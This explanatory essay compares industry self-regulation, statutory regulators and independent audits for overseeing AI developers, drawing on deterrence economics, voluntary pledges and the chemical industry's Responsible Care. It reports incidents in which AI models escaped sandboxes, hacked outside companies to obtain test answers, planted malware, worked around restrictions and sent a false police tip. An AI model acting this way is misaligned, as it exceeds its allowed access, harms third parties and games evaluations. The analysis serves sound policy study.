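# Independent audit, industry self-regulation and statutory regulators: which works better for overseeing AI developers

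## Three ways to oversee AI developers and how to compare them

Oversight of AI developers covers the rules for companies that build artificial intelligence systems, checks on whether they follow those rules, and the consequences when they don't. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The three basic designs for oversight all predate AI.

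Under self-regulation, companies write the rules they follow and check their own compliance, either alone or through an industry body that they fund and govern. A statutory regulator is a public authority with legal powers to demand information, inspect, order changes or impose penalties. In an independent audit, an outside party with no stake in the result checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard.

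Most real arrangements mix the three. In December 2026 the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The government announced that scheme, but the companies hire the auditors. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) surveys other American proposals, which start from state bills, federal bills, executive action or the industry itself.

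### One safety claim under each design

Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, because a filter blocks such requests in every version that customers can use.

Under self-regulation, the developer's own safety team tests the filter. The team follows the developer's safety framework, a written policy on which dangers to test for and what to do when a model reaches a stated level of risk. Managers read the results and decide whether to release the model, and the public gets a summary. An industry body might supply a shared test or ask its members to report their scores.

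The law determines what a statutory regulator can demand from developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the possible demands into four kinds: notice before a frontier training run, information about physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. It proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky systems. A regulator with these powers could ask for the records behind the filter claim and, if it found a version without the filter, order a correction or impose a fine.

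An independent auditor treats the announcement as a statement to verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists checks that suit this case. The auditor can question several versions of the model with the filter on and off, and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described. The auditor can also use statistical signatures to confirm that the model under test is the one customers get, and decision records and staff interviews to learn how the release really went. The full report then goes to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while outsiders read a shortened version. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess models for developers, so they have expertise in auditing but also a stake in it.

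### What makes checking hard

All three forms of oversight need information that the developer holds. An outsider can use the public product but cannot see the training records, the unreleased models or the internal tests that went badly. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details are trade secrets and others, such as exactly how a safeguard works, would help people break it. Much of the rest means little to a reader without specialist training.

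Competition makes the problem worse. Thorough testing is expensive and delays a release by weeks. A less careful rival can spend less and make much the same safety claim, and customers have trouble telling the two developers apart. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure inside companies, where safety teams may have to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

What the checker examines also matters. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In the example, an evaluator might give the model a thousand dangerous requests and count the refusals. The count can be accurate even if the developer's claim is false, because the claim was about every version that customers use. An audit of the company's practices has to check whether the claim holds for all those versions, and it may include evaluations.

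Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one well-behaved part, and they describe four ways it can happen. A developer runs many models at once, so the auditor may see the flagship and miss a version with weaker safeguards that went to one customer. Settings can change after the test, as when an engineer relaxes the filter a month later. Safe parts can combine badly, as when a user splits a forbidden request across two harmless-looking chats. And a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without a filter. A model test alone would catch none of these. An audit might, depending on how much the auditor gets to see, so some auditors give their conclusion an assurance level, which grades how much confidence it deserves.

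### The case for each design

Self-regulation's advantages are expertise and speed. People inside an industry know its practices better than officials do, so they can write workable standards more cheaply, and their less formal procedures let them amend those standards faster. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey of the economic research, adds that the industry pays the running costs, which taxpayers would otherwise bear. Firms also have some reason to police each other when customers can't judge quality in advance, since one bad supplier hurts everyone's reputation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator of American securities brokers. By September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release, according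 to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The standard objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or auditor serves the interests of those it should be checking. A public agency may be captured gradually, but under self-regulation, in a line that Ogus quotes, capture "is there from the outset". Studies of advertising and commodity exchanges in the same survey found that industry bodies became strict mainly when they saw a threat of state intervention.

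A statutory regulator can legally require a developer to hand over documents, and the developer cannot leave the scheme after a bad finding. The regulator also answers to courts and elected governments, which an industry body does not. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) make an economic argument in *Law, Public Enforcement of* that private lawsuits work when victims know who harmed them, but society may need public investigators when they don't. For example, a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which AI model wrote the malicious code. A regulator's usual weakness is a lack of expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as models change. A regulator that relies on the industry to explain its own technology is also open to capture.

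An independent audit is meant to provide a credible check of confidential evidence: the auditor examines what the public cannot see and reports a conclusion the public can use. Companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them. But auditors often depend on the company for access and, under the auditee-pays arrangement, for their fee, and they cannot punish anyone. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

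### When does the threat of a penalty work?

Economists have a simple way to ask whether a threat will change behaviour. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking a rule as an ordinary choice, which a person makes when the expected benefit beats the alternatives. Apply that to a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, and it complies when

p × q × F > G

Here p is the chance that someone checks, q is the chance that the checker finds the breach and reports it, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach. In accounting, DeAngelo defined audit quality in 1981 much like q, as the joint probability that an auditor discovers and reports a breach. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality.

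In a hypothetical case, a developer can earn an extra $20 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model a month early. The fine for skipping the test is $200 million, and the chance of a check is 50%. If there is a check, a competent, honest auditor finds and reports the breach 80% of the time. The expected penalty is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × $200 million, or $80 million. This is more than the developer would gain, so it runs the test.

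An auditor with a reason to keep the client happy might still discover the breach 80% of the time but report only one discovery in sixteen, which would lower q to 0.05. The expected penalty would then fall to $5 million, less than the developer would save by skipping the test.

| Situation | p | q | F | Expected penalty | Does the developer comply? (G = $20m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest auditor | 0.5 | 0.8 | $200m | $80m | Yes |
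| Dishonest auditor | 0.5 | 0.05 | $200m | $5m | No |
| Dishonest auditor, certain check | 1 | 0.05 | $200m | $10m | No |
| Dishonest auditor, fine of $800m | 0.5 | 0.05 | $800m | $20m | Breaks even |
| Honest auditor, fine of $60m | 0.5 | 0.8 | $60m | $24m | Yes |

A $60 million fine with an honest auditor deters better than an $800 million fine with a dishonest one. Doubling the number of checks doesn't make up for the auditor's dishonesty either.

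False accusations also weaken the threat of a fine. If the auditor also reports 10% of innocent companies, complying no longer guarantees that a company avoids the fine, so the deterrent depends on how much complying lowers that risk. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the 0.8 in the example becomes 0.7, and the deterrent shrinks from $80 million to $70 million.

Both p and q depend on how the auditor spends limited time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. This auditor has a 32% chance of catching any given defect in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks in AI, so three years is a long wait. The book recommends raising the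 detection rate, for example with automated checks, and focusing inspections where defects are likely.

Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, but showed that in his model this is true only if offenders like taking risks. A stronger, practical argument for improving detection is that a fine cannot usefully exceed what the company can pay.

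The value of p can also depend on the checker's incentives. Suppose audits are costly and the auditor chooses when to do them. In the simplest version of this game, the auditor checks just often enough to make the developer indifferent between complying and cheating. With the honest auditor above, that means p = 20 / (0.8 × 200), or 12.5%. Doubling the fine lowers p to 6.25% but doesn't change the rate of cheating, which depends on what an audit costs the auditor and what the auditor gains by catching someone. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to the training of AI models, discusses this "paradox of penalties" and notes that later researchers have disputed how well it holds in repeated games. A law that fixes the frequency of audits removes the auditor's choice of when to check.

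The formula leaves out several things. Customers may leave a company after a bad finding, and injured people may sue it, and either can cost it more than the official fine. Executives act on the p they perceive, which may lag behind the real one. Some also care about safety, or obey the law because it is the law. Polinsky and Shavell accept that such norms help enforce the law, but observe that large private gains often outweigh them. Finally, G is only the developer's gain. A shortcut worth $20 million to the company could expose everyone else to far greater losses, which no fine would repair.

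### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* that if companies act from mixed motives, a regulator should not rely only on fines or only on trust. Under their approach, called responsive regulation, the regulator begins with persuasion and gets tougher only when a company fails to cooperate.

Braithwaite's earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, explains why neither persuasion nor punishment works alone. Companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mostly punishes loses the goodwill of companies that meant to comply, spends its budget in court, and encourages companies to look for loopholes. Braithwaite proposes an enforcement pyramid. Most activity happens at the base, where officials talk to the company. If talking fails, they send a warning letter, then seek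 a civil penalty, then prosecute, then suspend the company's licence, and finally revoke it. When the company returns to compliance, the regulator forgives it.

The middle steps matter a great deal. Some agencies lack them and have only one serious power, such as taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that they can hardly ever use it. Companies know this, so the threat is not very credible. In the formula, F is enormous but the chance that anyone will impose it is close to zero. A ladder of smaller sanctions gives the regulator a next step it can plausibly take.

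Braithwaite draws a similar pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and detailed state rules with automatic punishment at the top. An industry stays free to regulate itself as long as it does so effectively. This fits Ogus's survey, which found that industry bodies act when they fear the state. The 1990 paper's evidence is only suggestive. Among 96 Australian agencies, one cluster held huge powers and almost never used them, but the data could not show whether those agencies got better results. Braithwaite also thought that regulators should rely more on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules, as AI does. But a regulator and an industry that talk constantly may grow too close. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary, Braithwaite therefore wants third parties in the process and argues that money will otherwise capture and corrupt it.

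### Six questions for comparing the designs

The labels "self-regulation", "regulator" and "audit" reveal little about whether an arrangement will work, since a weak regulator may see less than a well-placed auditor. Six questions get closer to it:

1. Who sets the standard? An auditor can only check against the rules that exist, and a company that wrote them may have left out whatever is inconvenient.
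2. Who checks? The checker may be the company's own staff, an industry body, a private auditor or a public inspector, with different skills and loyalties.
3. Who chooses and pays the checker? This bears most directly on whether a checker who finds a breach will report it.
4. What does the checker see? Access to a public product supports much weaker conclusions than access to internal records, unreleased models and staff.
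5. What follows a bad finding? The answer could be a private letter, a published report, a fine, the loss of a licence, or nothing.
6. How far does the arrangement reach across places and borders? A check may cover one office, one product or one country while the risky work goes on in another.

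## AI companies' voluntary pledges, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the American government has dealt with frontier developers mostly by asking for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

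In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the signatories promised to test their systems' security before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The remaining commitments were to report publicly on what models can and can't do, to study social risks, and to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

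Hardly any of these commitments came with a number or a date. A company could keep the testing promise by hiring two experts for a week or twenty for three months. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best of mid-2023, so a company that never built one had nothing to test. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but no official had the job of checking on them in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can sue over deceptive claims, but deception is hard to prove when the promise is vague.

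### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members fund and govern it. In October 2023, the founders and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

The Forum mainly publishes technical papers on how to test for dangerous capabilities, what a safety framework should contain and how to secure model weights. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is useful because competitors might otherwise each discover the same flaw separately. But the Forum has no inspectors and cannot fine a member, and a developer can stay out, as xAI did when it was building its first models.

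### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, and a few others signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and what the company would do before the risk reached that point. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

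Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. The company picks a danger, such as biological weapons, and sets a threshold by describing the ability that would make a model dangerous, for instance giving real help to someone with only basic scientific training. Staff test for that ability as models improve. If a model has it, or if staff cannot rule it out, the company must add the safeguards specified for that level, which cover both misuse by customers and theft of the weights.

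*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Mistral, which had signed at Seoul, was not among them. The Seoul promise therefore changed what many companies did, at least on paper. Unlike most of the White House commitments, it set a deadline and called for a document that anyone could look for.

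### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight 2023 commitments into specific criteria and scored each of the sixteen companies on the percentage it had met, based on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

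A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. If two companies guard their model weights equally well but only one describes its precautions on its website, only that company gets the marks. The other's silence might be deliberate, since a detailed description of its security would help someone steal the weights. A company can also earn marks for a practice that it describes and then neglects. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. They also note that the commitments fit some signatories poorly, because the AI supply chain includes firms that don't train frontier models.

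The *AI Safety Index* covers more than companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, collects public documents and survey answers, and a panel of outside experts grades each company on them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company got more than a D on "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans. The grades depend on the panel's view of good practice, and the panel has less evidence about companies that ignore the survey.

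*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only the frameworks, scoring twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or named the capabilities that would make them pause development.

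Companies do much better against the promises they wrote than against outside standards, although OpenAI's 83% and the 35% ceiling measure different things. All three exercises relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, so none could establish whether staff followed the documents when a launch was close.

### Promises kept, delayed and rewritten

Companies did keep some demanding promises. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could not rule this out, which was sufficient reason under its framework to apply them. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with its ChatGPT agent.

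Companies often published safety reports on new models late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety report, a short one, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but the company said it was meeting them. xAI had a draft framework ready by the Paris deadline and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the safety report in August. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, a classification that let the company decide whether its promise applied.

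In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team never received it.

The frameworks also changed. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In May 2025, shortly before its security standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that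 it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued.

Kaplan may be right about that. If so, the original promise had an unwritten condition, and it could bind Anthropic only until keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. Because Anthropic can amend the framework by itself, the framework constrains the company least when it is falling behind its competitors.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

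In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), the models included one already in public use and one still in testing. They escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests, and exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Security staff at Hugging Face spotted signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI says its own staff did too.

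The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Some months earlier, a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and Anthropic's models had used it to break into three companies, taking data from one and leaving malware at another. Nobody noticed any of this at the time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Meta then disclosed an incident of its own, and that Anthropic had reported a fourth case by late September. The same month, Nextgov, which covers government technology, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

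Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the idea. Even so, they are right in their main point that no independent institution would have found these incidents or forced anyone to report them. Hugging Face might have reported its own break-in, but as far as anyone has said, Anthropic's victims did not know they had been attacked.

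According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, better detection would not have been enough, because some of OpenAI's staff had already seen the danger and executives did not act on it.

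### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed an agreement with the leaders of six companies on the day that report appeared. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The "super intelligence" in the Accord's title is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence in general, so the title does not limit the Accord to machines smarter than people.

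The Accord is a page of text and a page of signatures, and the American Presidency Project, an online archive, holds a copy. Most of the wording also appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
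2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In the example of the biological-weapons filter, the engineers who run it would form the first layer. A separate team would check that the filter was on in every version, an outside firm would repeat the check, and all of them would report to the board committee. If such a committee had existed at OpenAI and received the warnings, executives could not have been the last people to decide what to do, though it is unclear whether the committee would have overruled them.

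The outside check improves on the 2023 pledges, which asked only for some testing by independent experts, but its wording leaves two large gaps. The Accord does not define a qualified or independent auditor, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, so a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. A developer could also agree a narrow scope with its auditor, pass, and let customers take the result for a general endorsement. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but two companies could indeed meet the same commitment with very different audits.

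The other gap is that the auditor has to determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer's policy is to review 1% of suspicious conversations and its staff do so, the auditor can give a clean report even if 1% is far too low. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, which might eventually produce a common minimum.

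| Pledge | Signatories | Outside check | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Independent experts do part of the testing | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later more | Companies explain what part outsiders play | Framework by February 2025 | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | External auditor or evaluator | None in the text | None |

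Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The official penalty, F in the deterrence formula, is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero no matter how often the auditor visits or how honest the auditor is. The only remaining deterrent is the damage a bad finding could do to a company's reputation or its standing with its own board. A finding can hurt a company's reputation only if it becomes public, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish the auditor's report.

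The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Basu reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord states that it may make sense over time to turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing binding rules, but Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. The companies therefore had little reason to fear the kind of state intervention that made industry bodies strict in Ogus's survey.

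### After the Accord

The first public sign that companies were carrying out the Accord came more than two months later, in December, when the White House said they would hire external auditors, as Stan reported. (The statement named SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had bought.) It left open how much the auditors will see and who will read their reports.

Other developments have been peripheral. The professional body for American accountants has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to offer a combined audit with new technical tests every quarter. Desai considers this promising but notes that better methods do not guarantee independent auditors. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence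 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But the Accord gives the government no part in checking the companies.

The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, but it has kept the terms confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders can judge a company against the Accord because its text is public, but they can't do that with a secret agreement, even if its terms are stricter.

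On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

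In one of the cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was slight, but Anthropic missed the incident in the same month it was searching its records for break-ins.

Self-reporting revealed facts that embarrassed the companies, and without it the public would probably know about few of these incidents. But it also depended heavily on chance. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had just announced one, and OpenAI's became hard to hide once Hugging Face had noticed it. A company that never searches its logs has nothing to report and looks safer than one that searches them, so the number of disclosed incidents doesn't reliably show which developer is more careful.

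Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Visibility into internal use would matter most here, because many of the incidents began in tests or internal work, before any customer was involved.

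### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

Companies had weakened their frameworks partly because rivals might not hold back. An agreement among all companies would, in principle, remove that excuse. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) also reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

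A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If a model always gives the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. More capable models have generally had lower scores, and perplexity takes little computing power to calculate. An agreement might therefore forbid a developer to go below a certain score until it had proved its safeguards.

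Anthropic answered within a week with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so if a limit covered only prediction, developers would shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

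A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, whereas they usually want high test scores. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI had published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which recorded a closely related measure taken on the company's own code. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on text they don't have, and scores on different texts are not comparable. A workable limit would need common test material that no developer had trained on, and someone outside the companies to run the test on unreleased models.

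The agreement would also need a way to deal with the developer that crosses the line first. Altman and Brockman's idea addresses the fear of losing to a careful rival, but a rival that refuses to sign is a harder case, and the leading Chinese laboratories have no obvious reason to accept limits written by American companies. Even among American companies, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law unless the government approved it. Still, within days of the proposal, the two companies had each published comparable kinds of data and were arguing about a specific measure, which is more than most earlier pledges achieved.

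### The case for pledges

Defenders of voluntary commitments make a good argument that companies can adopt them quickly. The Accord came less than three months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Few legislatures could pass a technical law that fast, and a hasty one might have required the wrong test for years. Companies can also promise things that a government would struggle to order, such as publishing information their rivals would like to have.

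Pledges can also lead to legislation. The safety framework began as one company's policy in 2023 and became a promise by sixteen companies in 2024. California and New York then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, and the European Union built its code of practice for general-purpose AI around a similar document. By then companies had working examples, so legislators did not have to invent the idea, and developers could hardly call it impossible. The White House commitments had a shorter legal effect. They contributed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

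A pledge can also take the place of a law if politicians cite it as a reason not to pass one. The more exact the pledge, the less easily this happens, because outsiders can see when a company breaks it and lawmakers can copy it. "Publish a framework by February 2025" was fairly exact, but "Partner with an independent auditor" will be too vague until someone decides who counts as independent, what the auditor must see and who gets to read the report.

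## Industry bodies in chemicals and nuclear power

In the 1990s the American chemical industry relied on an industry body about as lenient as the Frontier Model Forum, while nuclear utilities have run a far more demanding one since 1979. Both industries acted after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the rest.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it a few years later and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people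 did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation.

The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures and specialists companies should have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each year every company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

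### Free riding and adverse selection

An industry's reputation benefits all its companies, whoever pays to improve it. Suppose 100 chemical firms of equal size can each spend $10 million on cleaner plants, and each firm's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $50 million to the whole group. If they all spend the money, each firm gains $50 million. But a firm's own spending brings it only a hundredth of the $50 million benefit, or $500,000, so it does better to spend nothing and benefit from what the others spend, which is called free riding. A firm can free-ride by staying out of the industry association, or by joining and neglecting its codes.

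Very large companies have less reason to do this. A firm with 30% of the industry would get back $15 million of the $50 million, so it would pay for cleaner plants even if nobody else did. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example of a company with enough at stake to join regardless.

Adverse selection arises when an association attracts companies with bad records, which have a lot to gain from a respectable label they can show to regulators, neighbours or a court after an accident. If the association cannot keep these companies out, outsiders can infer little from membership about how a company behaves, and careful members get less for their effort.

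Some scholars expected Responsible Care to work anyway, because executives could embarrass laggards at industry meetings and members could learn cleaner methods from each other. King and Lenox tested whether this was enough.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 of 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

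Some of the chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox divided the weight of each release by the amount that legally counts as a reportable spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit each year:

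relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

Large, well-known firms and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to join. Firms with dirtier plants than their peers were also more likely to join, as adverse selection would predict, although some may have joined to learn how to improve.

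Because members chose to join, a simple comparison with non-members could mislead. King and Lenox therefore first adjusted for size, visibility, line of business and existing emissions. They found that members' relative emissions improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members', on a scale where the typical spread between firms was 0.8. This method cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured. Their second method, called fixed effects, removes every lasting difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Firms still appeared to improve more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so the second test had little evidence.

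Neither method showed any sign that members improved faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the acceleration after 1990 came almost entirely from non-members. Their yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have redirected outside pressure to companies that had not joined.

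In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise both methods and propose another way to handle self-selection. If a firm joins because of local pressure on its New Jersey plant, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to isolate this kind of membership. Members' plants still polluted no less than comparable plants, and in several versions of the analysis they polluted more.

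The results for accidents were much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

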